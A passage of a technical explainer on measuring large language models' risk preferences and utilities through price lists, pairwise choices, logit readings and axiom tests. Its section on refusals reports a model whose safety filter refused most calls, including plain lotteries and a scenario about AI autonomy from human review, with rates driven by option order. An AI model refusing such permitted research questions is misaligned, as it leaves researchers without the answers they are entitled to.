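| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 9.50 | 9.02–9.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 9.50 | 9.02–9.98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 9.50 | 9.02–9.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 9.50 | 9.02–9.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | 9.50 | 9.35–9.65 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 9.60 | 9.39–9.81 |
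| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 9.64 | 9.45–10.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 10.44 | 10.01–10.57 |

Four models have identical results, including a certainty equivalent of 9.49 tokens. The fit gives these results when a model always gambles if the sure amount is 9 tokens and always takes the sure amount if it is 10. At 10 tokens the two options have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral agent may choose either, and these models evidently choose the sure one. Their answers show only that the switch happens between 9 and 10, and the fit puts it near the middle. This is why Mikaelson and colleagues describe 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality.

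A risk-neutral model that gambled when offered a sure 10 tokens would score 10.5, and one that split its answers evenly would score 10. So Llama's 10.44 and GPT-5.6's 9.50 could come from two risk-neutral models that break the tie differently. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing a lottery whose expected value is not one of the sure amounts on the list. If the prizes are 21 and 0, the expected value is 10.5, so a risk-neutral model gambles at 10 tokens, takes the sure amount at 11, and scores 10.5.

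When a model switches completely from one amount to the next, such as from 9 to 10, its choice curve is a step. Steeper logistic curves fit a step better, and a steep enough curve fits almost perfectly wherever it crosses 50% between 9 and 10. Mikaelson and colleagues add a small penalty on large coefficients (a ridge penalty) to keep the slope finite. The likelihood interval for the indifference point correctly covers nearly the whole gap between 9 and 10.

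GLM-5.2 also scores 9.50, but its interval is much narrower. This can happen only if the model gave mixed answers at some of the amounts near the switch. The proportions of those answers show where the curve crosses 50%, so a noisier model can give a more precise estimate.

When a model switches from the lottery to the sure amount in a single step, repeating the questions doesn't locate its indifference point more precisely. In the study's stability tests, the certainty equivalent of Gemini 3.8 Flash had a standard deviation of only 0.002 tokens. This measures how consistently the model repeats its choices, but its indifference point could still be anywhere within a one-token step, which is 10% of the expected value. Only sure amounts that are closer together can narrow the range. The study's test of dollar stakes used 41 amounts spaced at 2.5% of the expected value. Tokens come in whole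 units, so a finer token list needs a larger lottery, such as 200 or 0 tokens against sure amounts of 90 to 110. This also raises the stakes, and some models respond to that.

People's choice curves usually rise gradually. Mikaelson and colleagues call a model's switch gradual if the share of sure choices rises from 25% to 75% over at least one step of the list. The distance between the 25% and 75% points is 2·ln 3 / β₁, or 1.78 tokens in the invented data. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several tests, and the other models rarely or never did.

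An order effect can look like a gradual switch. Suppose a model switches sharply between 8 and 9 tokens when the sure amount comes first, and between 10 and 11 when the gamble comes first. In the pooled answers, it chooses each option half the time at 9 and at 10 tokens, as if it were unsure. The researchers therefore include the order in the fit when they measure how gradual a switch is.

### Two-round searches and single numbers

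Most of the 550 calls for a price list go to amounts far from the switch, where the answers are nearly unanimous. A two-round search concentrates on amounts near the switch. *LLM economicus?* used such a search, which *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) describes and then replaces. In the first round, the model sees seven sure amounts in one prompt and accepts or rejects each. The second round offers evenly spaced amounts between the two where the model switched. The certainty equivalent is the midpoint between the two neighboring amounts where it switches in this round.

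The first-round amounts are spaced logarithmically, so some gaps are much wider than others. For a lottery with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50, *LLM economicus?* offered sure losses of $50, $52.60, $56.41, $62.01, $70.23, $82.29 and $100. The expected loss of $95 falls in the widest gap, which is $17.71, while the narrowest is $2.60. The prompt also included the expected value.

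*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* reports that GPT-4o often misread the size of sure losses in this search. When the prompt gave the model a personality, it often accepted every sure amount or rejected every one. Without a switch between accepting and rejecting, the second round has nothing to refine. These patterns don't show an extreme attitude to risk either, because the list runs from the worst prize to the best. A model that accepts every amount is taking the worst prize for certain over a lottery that can't do worse and might do better.

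The researchers therefore asked the model to state a single amount instead: the smallest amount of money it would accept in place of the lottery, or the most negative amount if the lottery had a negative expected value. The model gave its reason before the number, and the researchers repeated the experiment 15 times. They got fewer outliers for lotteries with negative expected values, and GPT-4o's answers for lotteries with only gains or only losses were almost equal to the expected values.

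Asking for a number takes much less compute than a price list, but it has two drawbacks. A model that reasons step by step before answering may simply report the expected value it has just calculated. A single number also provides no check on consistency, so a model that would answer a price list erratically may still give a plausible number, and the experimenter can't detect the problem.

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) used both kinds of question on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. The lotteries paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. For the single-number question, the model started with $100 and stated the most it would pay to play a lottery. For the choice questions, it picked one of two lotteries, then compared its pick with a new random lottery, and so on for 3,000 choices.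 Lotteries the model prefers turn up more often among its picks.

The choices gave a map of preferences with finer gradations than the stated prices did, but Zhu and colleagues smoothed the map from the choices, which may explain some of the difference. The most an agent would pay for a bet also differs slightly from the bet's certainty equivalent, because paying leaves the agent poorer. If an agent has $100 and its utility is the square root of its wealth, an even chance of $100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of $45.71, but the agent would pay only $43.75 for it.

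A sensible compromise is to ask the model for its indifference point a few times, use the answers to decide where the price list needs the smallest steps, and estimate indifference only from the model's choices.

### Answers that don't form a curve

The logistic fit returns a certainty equivalent for almost any set of answers, including answers that no preference could produce. *LLM economicus?* therefore included a competence test. To pass, a model had to answer at least 80% of its lists consistently, meaning that every sure amount it rejected in a list was lower than every sure amount it accepted. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed, out of nine models from 2023 and early 2024.

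With repeated calls, the share of sure choices can fall by chance, so the test must allow for noise. In their combined analysis, Mikaelson and colleagues discard a curve if the share falls from one amount to the next by more than 5 percentage points and by more than 2.25 standard errors. With 50 answers per amount, a fall from 30 sure choices to 18 counts as a reversal, but a fall from 30 to 22 does not. They also discard a curve if the certainty equivalent is at either end of the list, if the model takes the lowest sure amount, or if it chooses the gamble over the highest.

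The last two rules make sense when the list runs from one prize to the other. On the list from 5 to 15, a model that takes 5 tokens over the lottery may just be very cautious. The √x agent from the earlier examples has a certainty equivalent of exactly 5 tokens for this lottery, so these rules would probably exclude it. If a model's switch point seems to be at or beyond the end of a short list, the experimenter should extend the list before discarding the data.

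Qwen3-8B failed most often. In plain dollar lotteries that paid either zero or twice the expected value, it took the sure amount however small it was, so there was no switch point to estimate. On lotteries with a narrow spread, its answers were too unstable to fit. It also produced the largest shift in the token experiments, 4.12 tokens, after the prompt tied the tokens to how another AI would be steered, but the choice curve was not monotone, so that estimate is unreliable. The same model shows a clean step in the table above, so a clean result on one prompt does not show that a model will give one on another.

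Reading the replies can show why a curve failed. Several otherwise consistent models failed on a question about a pension fund, in which the lottery was over annual returns of 2% or 12%. They compared average returns in some replies and calculated how much the money would grow over ten years in others. GPT-5.6, for example, calculated 0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰, or about 2.16 times the original sum. If a model uses different rules at different sure amounts, its curve can fall as well as rise.

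Discarding bad curves also changes what an average measures. Qwen3-8B's average position uses only six of the study's 21 token tests and realistic scenarios. It therefore describes the model's attitude to risk in the situations it could handle, which may differ from its attitude in the others.

### Refusals

Mikaelson and colleagues had to leave Claude Opus 5.5 out of their analysis because it refused so many calls. It refused every call when it chose tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no use, and 69% of calls when it chose for a human and the tokens were not tied to money. In the realistic scenarios, it refused 70% of calls about AI systems and 33% of calls about human affairs. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had each received about 18,000 calls and refused none.

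The refusals seem to depend more on the wording than on the risk. They came from a safety filter that gave no reason. One scenario offered an AI system either a fixed share of decisions that it could make without human review or a gamble on a larger or smaller share. The filter refused 89% of the calls to Opus 5.5 when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. It also refused up to a third of the calls for some lotteries with no story, and neither the expected value nor the spread explained which ones.

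Dropping the refusals would bias an estimate when the refusal rate depends on the order of the options. The invented model switches between 8 and 9 tokens when the sure amount comes first and between 10 and 11 when the gamble comes first. With 25 calls per amount in each order, its pooled certainty equivalent is 9.5. If it refused at the rates of the autonomy scenario, about 25 answers per amount would remain with the sure amount first and 3 with the gamble first. The share of sure choices at 9 and 10 tokens would rise from 50% to about 90%, and the fitted certainty equivalent would fall to about 8.7, making the model look more cautious even though its preferences had not changed.

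Fitting each order separately and averaging the two results brings the estimate back to 9.5, as long as the few answers the model gave resemble the missing ones. They may not, for example if the model refuses mainly when it would otherwise have gambled. A more careful approach is to count every refusal first as a sure choice and then as a gamble, and to report both estimates. When a model refuses more than half of the calls at some amount, the true share of sure choices there could be on either side of 50%, so the answers at that amount don't help locate the switch. No estimate is possible for the choices Opus 5.5 makes on its own behalf.

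Mikaelson and colleagues nevertheless describe Opus 5.5 as more extremely risk averse, citing its refusals. A refusal selects neither the gamble nor the sure amount, so it gives no certainty equivalent. Caution is also an unlikely explanation for many of the refusals, given the effect of order. It is better to report refusals separately. Buchanan and Foster's "completeness index" does something similar by measuring the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. For a price list, the experimenter should publish the share of answers that select one of the two options, for every sure amount and both orders.

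## Outcomes without a money scale: pairwise choices and logits

A price list needs an amount that the experimenter can raise step by step, and an outcome such as "The United States implements a national carbon tax" has no such amount. The experimenter could find a probability equivalent for it, but every outcome would need its own series of lotteries. Researchers who want utilities for hundreds of outcomes usually ask the model which of two outcomes it prefers, and work out the utilities from how often it picks each one.

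Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models, all now several generations old, choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. In each prompt, they presented two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B".

### From choice frequencies to utilities

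A random utility model explains mixed answers by letting utilities fluctuate. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome o has a mean utility μ(o) and a variance σ²(o). The model behaves as if it drew a fresh utility for each outcome from a normal distribution at every comparison, then picked the higher one. It follows that

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

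where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose x is the discovery of a new species in the Amazon and y is a new world record by a famous athlete. Mazeika and colleagues usually give the model each prompt ten times in each order, at temperature 1. Say the model picks x in 8 of 10 calls when x comes first and in 7 of 10 when it comes second, or 75% overall. Since Φ(0.674) = 0.75, the fraction inside Φ's brackets must be 0.674. If both variances are 1, the denominator is √2, and the utility difference is 0.674 × √2 ≈ 0.95.

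Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of the utility difference. With 15 out of 20, a 95% interval for the true frequency runs from about 53% to 89%, so the difference could be anything from 0.1 to 1.7. Comparisons with other outcomes narrow this range.

We also have to estimate the variances from those comparisons. If both variances were 4 instead of 1, the same 75% would mean a difference of 1.91. Three outcomes give three frequencies, but we have to estimate three means and three variances. Fixing the zero and the unit still leaves four unknowns. Five outcomes give ten frequencies and eight unknowns, so the data can start to constrain the estimates.

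Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which would take about 2.5 million calls per model. Mazeika and colleagues therefore choose the pairs as they go:

1. Ask about a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit the model.
2. Among the remaining pairs, look for those whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far.
3. Ask about a batch of these pairs, filling up with random ones if there are too few, and fit again.
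4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

They report that this predicts choices better than random sampling with the same number of queries. Close pairs are useful because their answers are mixed. In the similar logistic model of Buchanan and Foster, the information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.01 at p = 99%, an answer at 99% gives about 25 times less information.

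### The spacing comes from noise

These methods involve no gambles. Suppose the traveller from the first example picks Cardiff over Bangkok 75% of the time, and Bangkok over Amsterdam 75% of the time. With equal variances, the fit puts Bangkok at 0.5, halfway between the other two, but her lottery answers put it at 0.75. Her answers are consistent because her choice frequencies reflect how reliably she picks the better city, while her lottery answers reflect how much risk she would take to get it. The two scales could agree if her opinion of Amsterdam fluctuated far more than her opinion of Cardiff and the fit had enough data to detect this.

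The main check that Mazeika and colleagues run on their fits tests the order of the utilities but not their spacing. They use the fitted utilities to predict held-out comparisons, and count a prediction as correct if it names the option that the model chose more often. Any other utilities in the same order would make the same predictions. Accuracy rises with model size, and the share of preference cycles (x over y, y over z, but z over x) falls below 1% in the largest models. Both results are evidence of a consistent ranking. In their background section, Mazeika and colleagues also describe utility as unique only up to monotonic transformations, which makes it ordinal.

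The assumed shape of the noise matters most for lopsided choices. If a model picks x over y 75% of the time and y over z 75% of the time, it should pick x over z 91% of the time under normal noise with equal variances and 90% under logistic noise, a difference no realistic experiment would detect. But if it picks one outcome over another 99.9% of the time, the implied utility difference is 4.6 times as large as for a 75% choice rate under normal noise, and 6.3 times as large under logistic noise.

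Unanimous choices are worse because they only put a lower bound on the utility difference. If a model picks x in all 20 calls, the data are compatible with any difference above about 1.5 (again with variances of 1). Intermediate outcomes can make it possible to estimate the difference if the model gives mixed answers about them. But a model that switches in a single step, as several did on the price lists, may give hardly any mixed answers. The fit then recovers little more than a ranking, even though the software still prints a number for every outcome.

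Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted means for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated above 0.99 across temperature settings. This suggests that the software works consistently, but it is little evidence that the spacing between the utilities is meaningful. When the answer is a single letter, changing the temperature multiplies every difference in log odds by the same factor, so the fitted utilities should keep roughly the same proportions regardless of what they measure.

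### Option order and forced choices

When GPT-4o had to choose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, it answered "A" regardless of the order in which the options were listed. With $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also stuck to one letter in close comparisons, but it favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow "indifferent" as an answer. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50% preference for each option, which made the utilities fit better across a wide range of models.

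Critics in an online discussion of the paper objected to forced choices. They argued that a person who thinks the question is misguided, or would rather do neither, still has to pick an option, and that this choice may have no connection with what the person would do in a real situation. The paper's first author replied that forced choices are standard in behavioural economics, and that a random utility model correctly represents an arbitrary pick as indifference.

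The reply works for an agent that really is indifferent. But an agent that can't compare two outcomes, or that rejects the question, may also answer "A" every time, and the fit will then give the two outcomes equal utilities. A small improvement to one option can help distinguish these cases. If $3,000 is exactly as good as the car, an indifferent agent should choose $3,100 over the car, while an agent that can't compare them may keep answering "A". The three amounts in the GPT-4o example are too far apart to show which happened. This test also doesn't show whether the answers predict what a model does outside a questionnaire.

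### Dollar amounts and exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues also used their utilities to calculate how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. They fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers N of people from each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X·ln(N) + b_X.

The exchange rate comes from the quantities at which two utility curves have the same height. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one life in Japan.

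If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp((b_Y − b_X) / a). A difference of 1.15 between the intercepts gives a rate of 10 when a is 0.5, and 100 when a is 0.25. So when utility rises slowly with the number of lives, a modest preference between countries produces a very large exchange rate. In the first case, with variances of 1, a model would favour the preferred country in only 79% of comparisons between equal numbers of lives.

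An exchange rate is an indifference point, so measuring it doesn't require cardinal utilities. The experimenter can ask the model to choose between one Japanese life and increasing numbers of American lives, and find where its choice switches, as with a price list. This would avoid both the noise assumption and the logarithmic curve.

The list of outcomes in the experiment on lives also included sums of money for the model. One critic reran part of the experiment and reported that GPT-4o mini had a 68% chance of choosing $30 for itself over saving a life. The paper's first author used the same prompt and got a probability of more than 95% for saving the life. The critic then found that the probabilities varied between batches of calls, sometimes favouring the money by about 60% to 40% and sometimes the life by about 90% to 10%. The order of the options had an even larger effect. In the critic's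 first test, the model almost always chose to save the life when the options were reversed.

The first author added that the sums were included only to sharpen the utility estimates, and that nearly all of them ended up at the bottom of the ranking. The money is therefore unlikely to have distorted the comparisons between countries. For the same reason, it was a poor scale for measuring the value of lives, because an outcome that loses nearly every comparison gives little information about how far below the others it is.

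The critic also noticed that the fit sometimes gave $600,000 a higher utility than $800,000, and suggested building in the assumption that more money is better. The first author preferred to leave the fit unconstrained, so that the shape of the curve could be checked afterwards. An unconstrained fit also lets us estimate how noisy the fitted utilities are just by counting the reversals, since we already know the right order of the sums.

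### The lottery test

Mazeika and colleagues ran a test relevant to the spacing of the utilities. They added lotteries to the list of outcomes and fitted a utility U(L) to each lottery L from the model's choices, as they did for any other outcome. They then compared U(L) with the expected utility calculated from the utilities of L's individual outcomes.

Explicit lotteries state their probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, while implicit lotteries require the model to estimate them. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely the model thinks each is to win.

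For both kinds of lottery, the average absolute difference between U(L) and the expected utility was smaller in larger models. For implicit lotteries, this difference had a correlation of −0.676 with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge. The exam scores therefore account for about 46% of the variation in this difference between models.

Close agreement between a lottery's utility and the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities would be evidence for a cardinal scale, because changing the spacing of the utilities breaks that agreement. For example, if two outcomes have utilities of 0 and 1, an even-odds lottery over them with a utility of 0.5 matches the average. Squaring all three utilities keeps their order but lowers the lottery's to 0.25, while the average stays at 0.5. If a model's utilities showed this agreement across many different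 lotteries, the scale inferred from noise in its choices would match the scale from its bets.

If the average gap between a lottery's fitted utility U(L) and its expected utility shrinks as models get larger, this is only weak evidence that larger models value lotteries more nearly at their expected utility. Smaller models answer less consistently, so their fitted utilities contain more error, which alone would widen the gap. Larger models might therefore do better on the test only because their utilities are less noisy. To rule this out, the experimenter could fit the utilities twice on separate sets of calls and check whether the lottery error is larger than the difference between the two fits.

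An average absolute error also doesn't show whether the errors tend to be positive or negative. The earlier agent with a weight of 0.42 on the better prize would value an even-odds lottery between outcomes with utilities 0 and 1 at 0.42, which is 0.08 below the expected utility. An error of this size would be easy to overlook because the utilities in the study run from about −3 to 3. But it would have the same sign in every such lottery, so a signed average would reveal it.

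Implicit lotteries are also harder to interpret because their expected utility depends on the probabilities the experimenter uses. If one possible election winner has a utility of 2 and the other 0, the expected utility is 1 at even chances but 1.6 if the first has an 80% chance of winning. If the model's utility for the lottery doesn't match the expected utility, the model may simply have different beliefs about the election. Even a match may depend on a lucky choice of probabilities. Explicit lotteries test the scale better because their probabilities are stated.

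### Reading utilities from logits

Anyone can inspect the internal numbers of an open-weight model, so experimenters can compute its choice probabilities from its token scores, called logits, instead of estimating them from samples. Buchanan and Foster use the logits as a utility index.

Their argument starts from the sampling rule, which is called softmax. Let s_i be the logit of token i and T the temperature. Add a random term to each logit to get a total

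U_i = s_i + T·ε_i,

and choose the token with the highest total. The ε's are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below e is exp(−exp(−e)). If token i draws the value e, a rival j ends up with a lower total with probability exp(−exp(−(s_i − s_j)/T − e)). Multiplying these probabilities over all the rivals and averaging over e gives

P(i) = 1 / Σ_j exp((s_j − s_i)/T) = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T),

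which is the softmax rule. With only two tokens, it reduces to the formula for P(A) in the first section.

This proof applies to every token that a model produces, including the next word of a recipe. It shows that softmax sampling can always be described as a random utility model, but not that the "utilities" measure what the model values. For that, Buchanan and Foster need a further assumption:

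s_i = κ·V_i + ζ,

where V_i is the cardinal utility of the option behind label i, κ is a positive scale factor, and ζ is the same for every token in the prompt. Subtracting one logit from another removes ζ, so

s_A − s_B = κ·(V_A − V_B).

If κ is the same in both prompts, a logit gap of 3 in one pair and 1.5 in another means that the first utility difference is twice the second. The assumptions about variances in the Thurstonian fit likewise make utility differences comparable across pairs.

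Logits can show differences in preference strength even when a model gives the same answer every time. At temperature 1, a model with a logit gap of 10 in favor of A chooses A 99.995% of the time, and one with a gap of 15 chooses it 99.99997% of the time. A thousand calls would probably not distinguish the two, but one reading of the logits does. It is still an assumption that the larger gap represents a proportionally larger difference in value.

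Logits also allow a better correction for option order. Suppose the utility difference between x and y adds 1 to the log odds of choosing x, and being listed first adds 3 to an option's log odds. The model then chooses x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, which corresponds to log odds of only 0.2. Buchanan and Foster average the log odds themselves, which are 4 in one order and −2 in the other, and recover the correct value of 1. Averaging the frequencies, as Mazeika and colleagues do, preserves which option is preferred but underestimates the difference whenever position has an effect.

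### The portfolio task

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, seven of them open-weight, on choices between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation between 10% and 55%. The prompt asked for the preferred portfolio and ended with "I choose Option", so the next token was the choice and the model couldn't reason first. For the proprietary models, the researchers mostly had to estimate the choice probabilities from repeated answers.

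They assume that the utility of a return x is x − β·x². The expected utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is then

V = μ − β·(μ² + σ²),

and a positive β means risk aversion. Regressing the corrected logit gaps on the differences in μ and in μ² + σ² gives κ and β.

An agent might have to choose between a portfolio with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20% and one with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. The difference in μ is 7, and the difference in μ² + σ² is 544 − 125 = 419. With the estimates for Qwen3-14B (κ = 0.632 and β = 0.0033), the utility difference is 7 − 0.0033 × 419 = 5.6 and the logit gap is 3.5, so the fitted probability of choosing the riskier portfolio is 97%. For Llama 3.1 8B (κ = 0.039 and β = 0.0091), the utility difference is 3.2 and the logit gap is 0.12, so the probability is 53%. Most of the difference between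 the two probabilities comes from κ.

Every model had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. The quadratic formula fitted the open-weight models' logits well, with R² between 0.89 and 0.98. But a quadratic utility function with positive β eventually falls as returns rise. With Ministral's β, any return above 44% would be worse than 44%, and many portfolios in the task have a good chance of returning more than that. It seems safer to treat β as a summary of the model's trade-off between return and risk in this task than as a description of its true utility function.

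### Stable rankings, unstable intensities

Before fitting the utilities, Buchanan and Foster checked whether the choices satisfied six conditions. Each has an index from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect:

- Completeness is the probability that the answer is one of the labels on the menu.
- Reflexivity compares the probabilities of A and B when both labels describe the same portfolio.
- Monotonicity requires the model to favour a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk.
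- Transitivity requires the choices among three portfolios to fit one ranking.
- Continuity requires a point of indifference on the way from a portfolio worse than some reference to one that is better.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the odds of A against B to stay the same when the experimenter adds a third portfolio that is worse than both.

IIA is a different condition from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns lotteries inside larger lotteries.

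All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The table gives the other indices, together with κ and β.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
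| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
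| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

The models rank portfolios consistently, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as a partial exception. But the strength of their preferences depends on irrelevant details, such as which portfolio comes first and whether the menu includes an option that nobody should want. This hardly matters for an ordinal utility, but it is a serious problem for a cardinal one, because the logit gaps are supposed to measure strength of preference.

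A model that always picks "A" between two identical portfolios has a reflexivity score near zero, but it ends up no worse off. Buchanan and Foster therefore counted how often the open-weight models chose the same position in both orders when the portfolios differed. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the fitted utilities were equal.

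Comparing IIA scores between models can be misleading. For a single comparison, the index is 2 / (1 + exp(D)), where D is the size of the change in log odds when the third option appears. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change of about 2.7, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 to a change of about 0.16. Dividing by κ converts these changes to utility, giving about 1.8 for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama. The conversion is rough because the scores are averages over many menus, but it reverses the models' ranking. Llama has the higher IIA score mainly because all its logit gaps are small.

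The IIA score falls as κ rises among the seven open-weight models, with Gemma 2 the only exception. The five proprietary models don't follow this pattern. Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to the menu are closely related, because models that score low on reflexivity often score low on IIA too. Part of the connection may arise because both indices fall when a larger κ multiplies the same disturbance in utility.

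Asking four small open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing increased the advantage or disadvantage of the first position, measured in logits. The estimates of β also changed. They fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097 for Gemma 2. A utility estimated from one-token answers may therefore not describe the same model when it reasons first.

### Recovering a known utility

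Buchanan and Foster also tested their estimator on models whose utility they had chosen. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to make their logit gaps match a target β, then estimated β from new menus. With a target of 0.0001 the estimate was 0.000087, and with a target of 0.0045 it was 0.00456. They report that both targets fall inside the 95% confidence intervals, but by their reported standard errors (0.000003 and 0.000017) both fall outside. The errors are still small, at 13% and a little over 1% of the target.

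This shows that the estimator works when a model's logits follow the formula. The training also rewarded the copies for ignoring position and irrelevant options, and their IIA scores were 0.95 and 0.80. Without this training, a model's logits may not follow the formula, and its choices may depend on position and irrelevant options.

For outcomes like laws or lives, there is no formula for V to fit, but the logits can still be checked with three outcomes. If logit gaps are utility differences on a common scale, the gap between x and z must equal the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z. Buchanan and Foster included this condition in their training, but their transitivity index uses only the signs of the gaps. If the gaps were 2 from x to y, 3 from y to z, and 1 from x to z, the index would count them as transitive, although the last gap should be 5. Anyone who reads cardinal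 utilities from logits should report how closely the gaps add up.

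## Testing whether one utility function fits the answers

Suppose a model picks x over y in 75% of calls, y over z in 75%, and z over x in 75%. No utility function can produce these majorities, because x's utility would have to be higher than y's, y's higher than z's, and z's higher than x's. A Thurstonian model with equal variances can still be fitted to these answers. Each outcome wins one comparison and loses another by the same margin, so the best fit gives all three the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. Someone who saw only the utilities would conclude that the model is indifferent between the outcomes. An experimenter therefore also needs tests that can detect when no single utility function fits the answers.

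### Preference cycles

An agent with a strict preference cycle can lose money without any bad luck. Suppose it prefers a kayak to a bicycle, a bicycle to a tent, and a tent to a kayak, and will pay $1 to swap any of them for one it prefers. If it starts with the kayak, it pays to swap it for the tent, then the bicycle, then the kayak again, and ends up $3 poorer with the item it started with. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

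A cycle in the answers can also come from noise. If a model is indifferent between three outcomes and picks at random, two of the eight equally likely results are cycles, so a quarter of such triples would look intransitive. *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* found transitivity violations in 5–13% of cases when four small open-weight models recommended films. This is below the rate for random picking, but some of the violations may come from films that the models rated about equally. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3. Most of the choices were transitive, and violations occurred only in versions tuned for chat or for following instructions.

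Majorities can form a cycle even if every answer follows a ranking. Suppose a model draws one of the rankings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y at random before each answer. It then picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two thirds of the time. A Thurstonian model can't fit this cycle, since the outcome with the higher mean utility in each pair must win more than half of the comparisons.

Cycles can also appear when the experimenter combines choices with valuations. Say a model chooses a 90% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $50, but values the first gamble at $8.50 and the second at $9.50. These answers imply that it prefers the first gamble to the second, the second to $9, and $9 to the first. Psychologists found such reversals in people in the 1970s. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that the choices and valuations of four models disagreed in 48.4% of cases at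 the lowest reasoning settings and in 30.7% at the highest. A utility function fitted only to the choices, or only to the valuations, would not reveal the conflict.

### Violations of independence

Transitivity is enough for a ranking of the outcomes, but a cardinal utility measured with lotteries also needs the independence axiom. A small version of Allais's paradox uses two choices:

- $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $45.
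- A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45.

Each option in the second choice is a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first. By independence, an agent that takes the $30 in the first choice should take the chance of $30 in the second. Suppose it takes the chance of $45 instead, and set u(0) = 0 and u(45) = 1. The first answer implies that u(30) is above 0.8. The second implies that 0.25·u(30) is less than 0.2, so u(30) is below 0.8.

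Probability weighting can cause this. With the weighting formula from earlier and γ = 0.61, chances of 80%, 25% and 20% get weights of 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26. An agent that values every dollar equally then values an 80% chance of $45 at about $27, so it takes the $30 instead. In the second choice, it values a 25% chance of $30 at about $8.70 and a 20% chance of $45 at about $11.70, so it chooses the chance of $45.

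The test can miss this agent if the amounts are badly chosen. If the sure amount were $20 instead of $30, the agent would take the chance of $45 both times and pass. An experimenter should repeat the test with several sure amounts, especially ones near the model's indifference point. A model that just computes expected values always passes this test and the other tests of independence.

### Betting consistency

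An agent that weights probabilities can still have a cardinal utility function. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency* (Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank, 2025) proposes a condition to test for one. An agent's preferences are betting consistent if an outcome that is midway in utility between two others when measured with bets on one event is also midway when measured with bets on a different event.

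Ghirardato and Pennesi (2018), in *A general theory of subjective mixtures*, describe a way to find a midpoint with bets on a single event E. Let x be the better outcome, y the worse one, and z the candidate for their midpoint:

1. Find the certainty equivalent of a bet that pays x if E happens and z if it doesn't.
2. Find the certainty equivalent of a bet that pays z if E happens and y if it doesn't.
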